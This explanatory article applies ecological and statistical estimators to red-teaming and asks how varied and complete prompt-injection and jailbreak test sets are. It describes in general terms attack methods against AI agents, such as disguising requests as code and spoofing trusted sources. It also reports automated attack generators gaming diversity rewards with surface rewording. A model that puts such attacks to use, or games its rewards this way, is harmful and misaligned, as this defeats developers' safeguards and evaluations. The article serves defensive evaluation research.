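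The cleanest remedy is to compare samples of equal size. The team draws 40 of the model's 200 prompts at random, scores them, repeats this many times and averages the results. With equal sample sizes, summed originality is 36 for the people and about 20 for the model. The method also works for flexibility. The model's 200 prompts cover 7 categories, so no sample of 40 can cover more. A team can also repeat the comparison at several sample sizes and plot the results as a curve.

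### Whether flexibility adds anything

Flexibility scores also tend to rise with fluency, and Weiss and Wilhelm tested whether they measure anything that fluency and originality don't. In their flexibility task, people got four letters and had to write as many different four-word sentences as possible with words starting with those letters. The variation in flexibility that fluency and originality didn't explain was not significantly related to working memory, mental speed or self-reported creative activities. Weiss and Wilhelm concluded that flexibility, measured this way, adds nothing useful to the other two scores and takes more effort to obtain.

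This result is fairly serious for psychologists, because if people who have many ideas also tend to have many kinds of ideas, a flexibility score adds little to what a fluency score already shows about a person. But it rests on a single flexibility task, and Weiss and Wilhelm want to see others tried. It matters less to a red team, which scores prompts rather than the people who wrote them, because a prompt set can have hundreds of entries and still contain very few kinds.

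Weiss and Wilhelm mention a piece of arithmetic that makes this clear. Fluency equals flexibility multiplied by persistence, where persistence is the average number of ideas per category:

N = K × (N/K)

The people wrote 40 prompts in 13 categories, or 3.1 per category, and the model wrote 200 in 7 categories, or 28.6 per category. The model's high fluency comes entirely from persistence. When one generator can reword its prompts with almost no effort and another can't, the number of prompts (N) is a poor guide to the number of categories (K), and flexibility becomes worth the effort of measuring. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic, not from any study of red teams.

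Dividing flexibility by fluency gives a ratio that normally falls as a set grows, because new categories become harder to find. Using this ratio as a shortcut therefore lowers the scores of large sets, much as summing originality raises them. The supplement gives a ratio of 7/11, or 0.64, for the cardboard box. The ratio is 0.33 for the people's prompts and 0.04 for the model's.

### Scores computed from the text

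Sorting hundreds of prompts takes work, so many researchers instead compute variety directly from the text. Three answers to the brick task can show how the common scores work: "use it as a doorstop", "wedge the gate open" and "use it as a hammer". The first two express nearly the same idea in different words, while the third differs from the first by only one word but describes a different use.

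Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. It is based on BLEU, a score for comparing machine translations with human ones, which checks how many of a text's word sequences also occur in some reference texts. Sequences are usually one to four words long. For the doorstop answer, the other two answers serve as the references. They contain 4 of its 5 single words, 3 of its 4 pairs, 2 of its 3 triples and 1 of its 2 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.67. (It also lowers the score of texts shorter than their references, which does not matter here.) The hammer answer gets 0.67 as well, and the gate answer, which shares no words with the others, gets 0. Self-BLEU is the average, 0.45, and the diversity score is one minus that:

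1 − Self-BLEU = 1 − (0.67 + 0 + 0.67)/3 ≈ 0.55

The score rates the doorstop and the hammer as near-copies and the doorstop and the gate as having nothing in common, although the doorstop and the gate are the more similar pair. It detects prompts made from one template well, but a generator that keeps rewording one idea can still score very well.

Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. The distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity of texts i and j. Then:

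Mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − sᵢⱼ) over all pairs

Suppose the doorstop and gate answers have a similarity of 0.8, and the hammer answer has a similarity of 0 to both. The three distances are 0.2, 1 and 1, and their mean is 0.73. The embedding has correctly placed the doorstop and gate answers close together, but the mean does not show how the texts are grouped. For example, one set of 100 prompts might consist of 50 copies of one text and 50 copies of another, with a distance of 1 between the two texts. Another set might consist of 100 different prompts, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other. Both sets have a mean pairwise distance of about 0.5, although the first contains two ideas and the second perhaps 100.

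*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models generate ideas for design problems, describes its diversity score as an average pairwise distance, but the formula in its appendix averages each idea's distance to its nearest neighbour. In the brick example this gives (0.2 + 0.2 + 1)/3, or 0.47 instead of 0.73. The nearest-neighbour version detects the 50 copies and gives that set a score of zero. But it penalises duplicates too heavily, since adding one exact copy of every prompt would reduce any set's score to zero without removing any ideas. The score also tends to fall as a set grows, because a larger set leaves less room between neighbours.

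A third kind of score measures distance from a reference set, such as older prompts or common answers, and is closer to originality than to variety:

Distance from a reference set = average over texts of the distance to the nearest reference text

If the three brick answers are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 away from the nearest common use, the score is 0.5. Replacing all three with copies of the second would raise it to 0.6, because the score doesn't measure how similar the answers are to one another.

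Real adversarial prompts can be far from the requests they started with but close to each other. Diao and colleagues measured how far several attack methods moved prompts from the original harmful requests, called seeds, and how far apart the finished prompts were. One method, which disguises requests as code, scored 0.745 for distance from its seeds but only 0.291 for distance between prompts. Diao and colleagues attributed such low scores largely to templates and fixed patterns of change. A template moves every request far from its seed but makes the finished prompts similar. In tests of five models by Carichon and colleagues, Qwen had the second-highest distance from a set of common ideas but the lowest diversity within its own lists.

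The Vendi score turns similarities into something like an effective number of categories, without needing categories. One writes the similarities of all N texts in an N × N table with ones on the diagonal, divides every entry by N and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These are N numbers that add up to one and show how the set's variety divides among independent directions. Then:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

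For the brick answers, the eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/3, 1/3 and (1 − 0.8)/3, or 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The Vendi score is 2.3, so the three answers are about as varied as 2.3 completely unrelated ones. The score would be 3 if the doorstop and gate answers had nothing in common and 1.9 if they were identical. The two sets of 100 prompts have the same mean distance, but the Vendi score is 2 for the copies and about 19 for the prompts that all differ.

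If two prompts have a similarity of 1 when they share a category and 0 when they don't, the non-zero eigenvalues are exactly the category shares. The people's prompts then have a Vendi score of 9.5 and the model's 3.8. These scores are higher than the effective numbers of 7.8 and 3.1 because the Vendi formula gives small categories more weight.

The Vendi score and the other distance scores are only as good as the embedding similarities they are computed from. If the embedding mostly picks up topic, a single pretext applied to fifty topics will look varied. Length can also distort the scores. Beaty and Johnson report that with one older method of computing distance, longer answers got lower scores whatever their content, and that removing filler words such as "the" and "but" solved only part of the problem. People and models may well write prompts of different lengths, so a team comparing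 them should check whether length explains any difference in scores.

None of these text scores depends on whether a prompt is valid. A collection of harmless questions about cooking, tax law and volcanoes could score higher than most adversarial prompt sets on all of them. So the team must remove irrelevant prompts before computing the scores, just as psychologists discard irrelevant answers such as feeding the box to the car.

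## Estimating what a prompt set has missed

The scores so far describe the prompts a team already has. Two measures can help estimate what is missing. Category coverage is the share of a fixed list of categories that a set reaches. Sample coverage is the estimated probability that the generator's next prompt will fall in a category already seen. The two can differ widely. If the team in the invented example uses the two sets' 15 categories as its list, category coverage is 87% (13/15) for the people and 47% (7/15) for the model, but sample coverage is 85% for the people and 99.5% for the model.

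Category coverage is the easier of the two to interpret if the list of categories is complete. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for prompt injections against AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The system's successful attacks reached every environment in which an attacker could plant text, and 98.4% of the agents' tools. Coverage can be calculated here because an agent's specification lists its environments and tools. No specification lists every way to mislead the agent, so a team can only estimate how many it has missed.

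### Why the missing categories matter

A model is only as robust as its defence against the approach that works best. Suppose a target model resists 90% of prompts that use role play, 80% of those that claim authority and 30% of those that imitate a trusted source. A red team that never imitates a trusted source will report a worst result of 80%, when the true worst is 30%. Damianakis and Psounis write this as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacks of class c. Then:

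lowest R(c) among the classes tested ≥ lowest R(c) among all classes

The two sides are equal only if the team has tested the weakest class, or one equally weak. Testing more classes can therefore lower the measured robustness but never raise it.

A category with only one or two weak prompts may count as covered even if the target's worst weakness lies there undetected. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. When the attacker had to use a single technique from the Structural Spoofing class, the model held out in only 36%. The general search had evidently not used that technique to its full effect.

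Gaps can also mislead a developer who is choosing a defence. He and colleagues tried three defences against their system. PI-Guard reduced attack success the most, from 52.4% of tests to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities (18.8%, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard), and that none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

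Safety training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study that added attacks clustered on two templates to a model's safety training. The success rate of a family of attacks not included in the training then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### The chance that the next prompt is new

The standard estimate of this chance is named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Böhme (2018) recounts in *STADS* that Turing devised it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

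It needs very little arithmetic. Take one of the people's 40 prompts at random and pretend that it arrived last, after the other 39. It is of a new kind only if no other prompt shares its category. Six of the 40 prompts are alone in their categories, so the chance is 6/40, or 15%. In general:

Chance that the next prompt is new ≈ f₁ / N

Here f₁ is the number of singletons, meaning categories with exactly one prompt. The model's set has one singleton among 200 prompts, so its chance is 1/200, or 0.5%. Sample coverage is one minus this chance.

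A short calculation shows why singletons carry the information. Suppose that category i comes up with probability pᵢ each time the generator writes a prompt. The probability that it is absent from the first N prompts and then turns up in the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The probability that it turns up exactly once in N + 1 prompts is N + 1 times as large, because its one appearance can come at any of N + 1 positions. Adding up all the categories gives:

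Expected chance of a new category after N prompts = expected singletons in N + 1 prompts / (N + 1)

*Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, sets out this identity and notes that, strictly speaking, f₁/N estimates the chance for a set with one fewer prompt. The difference is small except in tiny sets.

The number of further prompts a team can expect to need before it sees something new is one divided by the chance that the next prompt shows something new. That is about 7 prompts for the people and 200 for the model.

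A team deciding whether to pay for another round of prompts has to look further ahead. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates how much one could discover in total from how much one will discover in a given time. The second problem goes back to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. A formula due to Good and his colleague Toulmin alternately adds and subtracts these numbers:

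118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species

For the people's prompts, the same formula gives 6 − 2 + 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, so another 40 prompts should add about three new categories. For the model, it gives −3, which is impossible because the number of new categories can't be negative. The formula is unbiased or nearly unbiased, but Orlitsky and colleagues put its typical error at around the square root of the sample size when the new sample is as large as the original. That is about 6 for the people and 14 for the model, which is larger than either estimate. The formula soon becomes useless as the new sample grows larger than the original. Smoothed versions work for larger new samples, but the ratio of new to original sample size that they can handle grows only with the logarithm of the original sample size. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate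 how much a language model knows but has not yet expressed.

### How many categories there are in all

The Chao1 estimator uses the numbers of singletons and doubletons (categories with exactly two prompts). Let f₂ be the number of doubletons and f₀ the unknown number of categories with no prompts. Suppose for now that the rare categories are all equally likely, and that each comes up λ times on average in a set of this size. The chances that a rare category comes up zero times, once or twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so f₁ = λf₀ and f₂ = λf₁/2.

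The people's set has six singletons and two doubletons, so λ is 2 × 2/6, or two thirds. Six singletons then imply 6 ÷ ⅔, or nine, unseen categories. Eliminating λ gives the general formula:

Chao1 = K + f₁² / (2f₂)

This gives 22 categories (13 + 36/4) for the people and 7.5 (7 + 1/2) for the model. Böhme uses a version with a small correction, which lowers the 22 to 21.8.

Rare categories are seldom equally likely, and when their likelihoods differ, the formula tends to underestimate the total. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, points out that the estimated share of categories found is then an upper bound on the true share. The people have found at most about 13/22, or 59%, of the categories they could reach.

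Chao1's lower bound can be very loose in a small sample. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) sorted 15 answers from a language model to the same question into six meanings, of which three came up once and two came up twice. They assumed that 21 other meanings remained unseen, each with a probability of 1%. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new meaning was 20%, close to the true value of 21%. The Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen meanings was 2.25, about a tenth of the assumed number. A small sample can therefore show fairly well how often something new will turn up without showing how many different things remain unseen.

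Capture-recapture starts from the overlap between two samples. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of a second catch carry the mark. Here the people's set serves as the first catch and the model's as the second. The people found 5 of the model's 7 categories. If they found the same share of all categories, then their 13 categories are 5/7 of the total:

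Total = 13 × 7 / 5 = 18.2

The two sets contain 15 categories between them, so about three remain that neither generator found. This estimate assumes that the model is equally likely to find a category whether or not the people found it. Obvious categories violate the assumption because both people and models find them, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If people and models specialise in different attacks, the estimated total is too high.

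| Estimate | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next prompt is new | 15% | 0.5% |
| Sample coverage | 85% | 99.5% |
| Categories found | 13 | 7 |
| Categories in all (Chao1) | 22 | 7.5 |
| Categories in all (capture-recapture, both sets) | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Average categories in 40 prompts | 13 | 5.2 |

### A nearly complete set with eight categories missing

The model's set has 7 of the 7.5 categories estimated from its singletons, and by the same estimate only one further prompt in 200 should add a new category. But the people found eight categories that the set lacks.

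The Good-Turing estimate may still be accurate for the model. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a prompt in some category, it will miss that category in 82% of sets of 200. Eight such categories would together add less than one percentage point to the chance that its next prompt is in a new category. A category the model never writes in adds nothing to that chance, and generating more prompts with the model will not reveal that the category is missing.

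The estimates therefore describe what a generator tends to produce, not the full range of possible failures. Böhme makes the same reservation about software testing, where the estimates hold only for inputs the testing tool can produce. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, imagine asking schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons for ideas for surgical instruments. Each group would have its own total number of possible ideas. A sample coverage of 99.5% is a good reason to stop running the same generator, but testing with other generators could still reveal new failures.

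Rarefaction compares the two sets at equal size by calculating how many categories a random part of the larger set would contain on average. If m prompts are drawn from N, the chance of missing a category with nᵢ prompts is the number of ways to choose m prompts from the other N − nᵢ, divided by the number of ways to choose m from all N. The chance of including the category is one minus this. In a draw of 40 from the model's 200, the category with one prompt has a 20% chance of inclusion, the category with two has 36%, the category with five has 68% and the category with 12 has 94%. The three largest are almost certain to be included. Adding these chances gives an average of 5.2 categories, compared with 13 in the people's set. A draw of 40 would also contain about 1.1 singletons on average, so the Good-Turing estimate of the model's chance of producing something new would be about 3%, still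 far below the people's 15%.

ASPIRE provides a real example of a search that succeeds often within narrow limits. Two language-model "experts" propose its tests. The Explore expert looks for new kinds of vulnerability, and the Exploit expert repeats, repairs and extends attacks that look promising. He and colleagues count a vulnerability as unique if no other has the same combination of consequence, injection method and environment, and at least one test of it succeeded. They ran the system with each expert alone and with both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for agents.

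| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A team that chose between the two single experts by success rate would have picked the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The Exploit expert was bound to be narrow on its own, since it could only work on candidates from a preliminary survey of the agent. The advantage of using both experts is harder to interpret, because each proposes up to eight tests a round and the pair may have found more only by running more tests.

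He and colleagues don't report singletons, but a search that keeps returning to the same 24 vulnerabilities would probably produce few of them. Good-Turing would then make that search look more complete than the one that found 81.

### Precedents in software testing and product design

Böhme brought these estimators from ecology to fuzzing, in which one program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another to make it crash. Each input counts as an animal, and each distinct path through the tested program's code counts as a species. Before this, testers had no good way to tell how much of a program they had left unexplored. Many judged it by the time since the last new path was found, but that time can change by four orders of magnitude within seconds.

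In one trial, Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 singletons and 70 doubletons. Good-Turing gave a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path, and the Chao1 estimate was that AFL had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours, that estimate had risen to 97.9%. Böhme concludes that a tester should continue at 12 hours and could reasonably stop at 24. This advice was sound, as the remaining six days added only about 300 paths.

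The estimated totals behind those percentages varied more. The estimate at 12 hours implies about 6,370 paths, and the estimate at 24 hours about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was 5,408. The earlier estimates were about 18% too high and 4% too low, even with tens of millions of inputs. A red team with 40 prompts should expect much larger errors.

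Kornish and Ulrich counted ideas for new products and services, which are closer to adversarial prompts. They collected 1,368 ideas from students in five courses. Most of the students contributed about five ideas each without seeing anyone else's. Raters then read overlapping lists of about 80 ideas and marked the ones that were essentially identical. Two ideas counted as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had marked them as identical. By this standard, 87% to 96% of the ideas were distinct, depending on the course.

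To estimate how many distinct ideas similar students could produce in total, Kornish and Ulrich used a form of capture-recapture that needs only one sample. If there are T equally likely ideas, a sample of N should contain

K = T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

distinct ones, and one can solve this for T. The estimates ranged from 1,103 ideas for classroom technology to 2,735 for web-based products. The uncertainty was considerable: the 95% interval for web-based products ran from 1,493 to 4,762.

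The formula treats every idea as equally likely. Kornish and Ulrich checked this by using the observed frequencies instead, and their totals rose by 4% to 10%. A red team can't assume the difference will be that small. For the people's 40 prompts in 13 categories, the formula estimates a total of 13.8 categories, while Chao1 estimates 22. Forty draws from 14 equally likely categories would find nearly all of them, but would rarely leave six with a single prompt each, as happened here. The formula can badly underestimate what is missing when a few categories attract most of the prompts.

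The results also depended heavily on how finely the raters divided the ideas. One course produced 290 ideas for student products, of which 271 were distinct, or 12% of an estimated 2,334 possible ideas. When the same ideas were grouped into broader categories such as travel or food, they covered 88 of an estimated 103 categories, or 85%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in items written by language models. With fine clusters, nearly every item was its own category, and the chance that another item would be new stayed near 100%. The same data gave bounded totals when the clusters were coarse, from about 191 categories for one benchmark to about 550 for another. An estimate of completeness is therefore hard to interpret unless the team also states how it defined a category.

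### When the assumptions fail

All these estimators treat prompts as independent draws, which reworded copies are not. Suppose each of the people's 40 prompts came with one reworded copy. The set would have 80 prompts in the same 13 categories and no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt falls in a new category would be zero. The opposite error occurs if a team keeps only one prompt per category before making the estimate. Every category is then a singleton, and the estimated chance is 100%. The estimates require a record of everything the generator wrote, including separate attempts at the same idea.

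Prompts written by the same person also depend on one another. Someone who has just thought of a good pretext may try it on several topics, or may avoid it from then on. Kornish and Ulrich simulated students who never repeated themselves and found almost no effect on the totals, but a student choosing five ideas from thousands would rarely have repeated one anyway. A red-teamer who writes ten prompts across a dozen or so categories would often repeat a category by chance, so avoiding repeats could affect the totals more.

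Eriksson's remedy is to treat the group as the unit. Different days of butterfly trapping are more plausibly independent than individual butterflies are, since members of a species gather in the same places. For a red team, the unit could be a person or a session. If it is a person, the team would count how many people used each category, and a category would be a singleton if only one person used it, however many prompts that person wrote. Four people give very little data this way, but four people can in fact reveal little about what a fifth would write.

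The generator also has to stay the same. AFL changes as it runs, because it keeps inputs that reached new paths and builds further inputs from them. In Böhme's trial, a forecast made after ten minutes had the share of the program's statements covered rising from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3%, and Böhme attributes the jump to this adaptation. Many automated red-teaming methods adapt similarly, by steering towards empty cells of a grid or by training on their own successes. Tava's attacking model produced less varied prompts as it trained, so singletons from its early rounds would overstate the variety still to come. A team can freeze a generator and estimate from a fresh batch, but the result then applies only to the frozen version.

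Labelling errors do the most damage in the smallest categories, which matter most to the estimates. If a labeller again puts nine prompts from the model's largest category into nine new categories, the set has ten singletons, and the estimated chance that the next prompt belongs to an unseen category rises from 0.5% to 5%. Chao1 rises from 7.5 to 16 + 100/2, or 66, even though fewer than 5% of the labels changed. A second labeller should check every singleton and doubleton before a team reports these estimates.

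A team that recalculates the estimate after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below some limit will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure that stays valid however often the tester checks it. They tested it by repeatedly drawing from about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. To show that the chance was below 10%, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average, all with correct labels. When it relied mostly on a cheap automated labeller, it needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions.

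Li and colleagues drew sessions from the same mix of tasks that they wanted to make an estimate about. Testers who draw from a different mix can correct for it by reweighting the results, but only if they know how much more or less likely each task is in testing than in use. Red teams seldom know this about adversarial prompts. The 15% and 0.5% in the example are the chances that the next prompt from a particular generator will be new, not that the next real attacker will find something new.

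The estimates also don't account for how much harm a failure would do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an unseen failure can be extremely unlikely and still do enormous damage, and that no amount of sampling can limit the expected damage if the possible damage is unlimited. A team worried about a specific catastrophic failure therefore has to write prompts that target it, even when the estimated chance of finding anything new is close to zero.

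## Checking that a diversity score means something

A program can calculate a diversity score for any set of texts, and the score will look precise even if it is meaningless. A score is useful only if higher-scoring sets of prompts find more failures or help developers fix more of them. Testing this takes time and money, so it makes sense to start with two cheaper checks: whether the score stays the same when only superficial features of the prompts change, and whether it matches the differences people see.

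### Edits that change the score but not the attack

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) notes that people don't think a set becomes more diverse when someone shuffles the words of a sentence or adds nonsense words to it, so these edits shouldn't change a diversity score. A red team can test this by making copies of its own prompts with superficial changes and recalculating the score.

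Training a generator to raise a diversity score is a much harsher version of this test, because the generator will exploit any edit that raises the score. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) describes RL-Hammer, a tool that trains a model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for success. The model tended to settle on one approach, so the researchers added a reward for variety and tried several ways of measuring it. The table gives the similarity of the resulting attacks under three measures, so lower numbers mean more variety.

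| Extra reward for lowering | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity as rated by a model | Test scenarios in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Similarity as rated by a model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| (Plain requests, no attack) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |

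Each version did very well on the measure it was rewarded for, but when the researchers read the attacks, they often found the same underlying approach. The version rewarded for low word overlap had varied its capital letters and swapped words. The version rewarded for low embedding similarity had put irrelevant questions in front of the same core text. The researchers give a few examples but don't count how often this happened.

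Checking a generator with a score it wasn't trained on exposes some tricks but not others. Embedding similarity would have exposed the first trick, since it rose from 0.65 to 0.72 while word overlap fell almost to zero. No score in the table would have exposed the second, because the attacks with irrelevant questions also had less than half the original word overlap, and the model that rated similarity rated them almost completely dissimilar. The bottom row helps to explain why, since plain requests with no attack technique look at least as varied as any of the trained attacks simply because they ask for different things.

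Text that many prompts share can cause the opposite error. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), three people compared sets of generated texts and picked the more diverse one. When many texts in a set began with the same content, people ignored it and judged what came after. The automatic score included the shared content, so it agreed less with their judgments. A red team could cut shared openings before scoring its prompts, but a shared opening may well be the approach the attack uses.

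### Longer prompts look more alike

Tava's finding that attacks lost variety during training rests on embedding distance, which depends on the attacks' length. Before any training, Tava sorted pairs of attacks by length. The average distance between two attacks on the same behaviour was 0.24 to 0.26 in the shortest third, depending on the run, and 0.20 to 0.21 in the longest third. During training, the attacks grew to 1.9, 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length in the three runs, so they would probably have scored as less varied even if they had still covered all the same ideas.

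To correct for this, Tava compared trained and untrained attacks within three bands of similar length and averaged the results. The correction raised the share of the original spread that remained after training from 63%, 61% and 63% in the three runs to 71%, 68% and 72%, removing about a fifth of the apparent loss. After eight of the twelve rounds, it removed nearly all of the loss in the third run, raising the remaining share from 79% to 99%.

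The correction is rough, because the band for the longest attacks has no upper limit, and in two of the runs at least 92% of the later pairs fell into it. Before training began, Tava had decided to count a loss as real only if the entire margin of error for the surviving share was below 75%. The uncorrected results passed this test and the corrected ones did not, although the corrected margins of error all stayed below 100%. The attacks probably became less varied, but by less than the first measurement suggested.

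### Agreement with people

The most direct way to check a score against human judgement is to have people sort a sample. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) did this with ten batches of 20 texts. Three people sorted each batch into clusters, and the average number of clusters served as the human measure of diversity. The paper's automatic measure put the batches in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. That is a very good result, but there were only ten batches, and the texts came from creative tasks rather than red teaming.

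Researchers can also use ready-made test sets. The best known are from Tevet and Berant (2021) and contain groups of texts labelled as high or low diversity based on human judgement. A score does well if a single cut-off separates the high-diversity groups from the low-diversity ones. *"I've Seen How This Goes"* (2026) used these sets to test a score based on how hard each new text is for a language model to predict after it has read the others. This score did 3.7% to 21% worse than a simple embedding score. The paper also reports a flaw in one of the test sets, where the low-diversity groups are rewordings of unusually dramatic endings. Those endings are hard to predict whether or not they are varied, so the test partly measures how dramatic the texts are.

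Diversity scores don't always agree with one another. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) ranked five methods of generating text by diversity, using three measures: ratings from a model acting as judge, embedding distance and word overlap. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlations between these measures were 0.60 to 0.65, so two measures put roughly eight out of ten pairs of methods in the same order. Word-overlap scores were already close to their maximum for sets that the judge rated only 2 or 3 out of 5. Word overlap can therefore identify a very repetitive set, but it can hardly distinguish a fairly varied set from a very varied one.

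Human ratings are an imperfect standard too, because people's judgements of diversity tend to be influenced by quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories. One method's stories averaged only 1.8 out of 5 for quality. People rated their diversity 2.95, just above the lowest-rated method's 2.82, although the automatic measure had scored the method better relative to the others. The researchers suspect that people are reluctant to call a set of bad stories diverse, even when the stories are very different.

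Raters of adversarial prompts could easily make the same mistake and credit a set with variety because its prompts look clever or alarming. A team could probably reduce this error by showing raters two prompts and asking whether one fix would stop both, instead of asking how diverse the set is.

### Diversity and attack success

A diversity score could be checked against attack success, which red teams already measure. *OpenRT* reports enough figures for 17 attack methods against GPT-5.2 to compare diversity with attack success.

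| Diversity score | Methods | Lowest success rate | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.70 | 6 | 11% | 48% | 99% |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 4 | 0% | 7% | 15.5% |
| Below 0.40 | 7 | 0.5% | 34% | 97.5% |

The most diverse methods did best on average, but the middle group did far worse than the least diverse one. Both the most and least diverse groups contain methods that almost always succeed and methods that seldom do. *OpenRT* concludes that a red team should use diverse methods to discover weaknesses and repetitive methods to exploit known ones.

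Some of the diversity scores are unreliable. *OpenRT* defines diversity as the average embedding distance between successful prompts, so a method with few successes is scored on few prompts. The success rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 requests per method. A rate of 0.5% would be a single success, with no second prompt to compare it with. One method has a diversity score of 0.604 and a success rate of 0%, although with no successful prompts there is no distance to average. Two of the three methods with diversity close to zero appear only in the results for models that accept images, and a score computed from text would not reflect any variety in the pictures.

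Even perfect figures wouldn't show whether diversity is worth having, because a success rate doesn't measure how many distinct weaknesses the attacks expose. For a developer, the more important result is how well the model resists attacks after being trained on these ones.

### A larger haul and a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for prompt injections. It ran two automated red-teaming tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small model acting as an agent on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282. By the usual standards, PISmith was much better.

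The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection. They tested the copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not used in the training. One attack used text written in advance. The other two repeatedly revised their text in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to about 250 attempts per task. Each copy's result is the number of tasks on which the most successful attack against that copy worked.

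The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on attacked tasks and earns a reward if it completes the user's task and ignores the injection. In supervised training, it learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. They also built a third attack tool as part of a system called PIPETTE. This tool earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses an approach it hasn't used before.

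| Tasks hijacked, out of 40 | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. He, Wang and colleagues think the extra attacks were mostly familiar approaches in new wording, so the model learned little from them. Both tools include some encouragement to vary the text they produce, but a tool can satisfy it by changing the wording and keeping the same approach.

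To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, without the details of the task. A program condensed the descriptions into 32 recurring approaches. A second language model then graded, from 0 to 1, how fully those approaches could explain attacks from an outside source. If a tool kept discovering useful approaches, its grade should have risen as its collection of attacks grew. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off early, at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine measurements. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama.

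The fall in PISmith's grade points to a problem with the measure. Adding attacks to a collection can't remove any approaches from it, so its true coverage can't have gone down. The researchers suggest that repeated approaches may crowd out the others when the program makes its list. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked the grading model against human labels.

### Other possible causes

The gap between 19 and 11 tasks could be due to chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, calls the test small and tough. If the two results came from separate random samples of 40 tasks, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten even if the defences were equally good. The other three gaps between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks,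 so we can learn little from those rows about the effect of collecting more attacks.

The 40 tasks were also unusual because the researchers picked ones on which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen model. They did this to focus their limited testing where the model was known to be weak. The results therefore come from a stress test and don't estimate how often attackers would succeed in general.

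Caution may explain part of the largest gap, since an agent that gives up easily is harder to hijack but also less useful. The Qwen copy trained by reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, compared with 60.8% for the copy trained the same way on PISmith's. But caution can't be the full explanation, because in two of the other setups the copy that completed fewer ordinary tasks was no safer.

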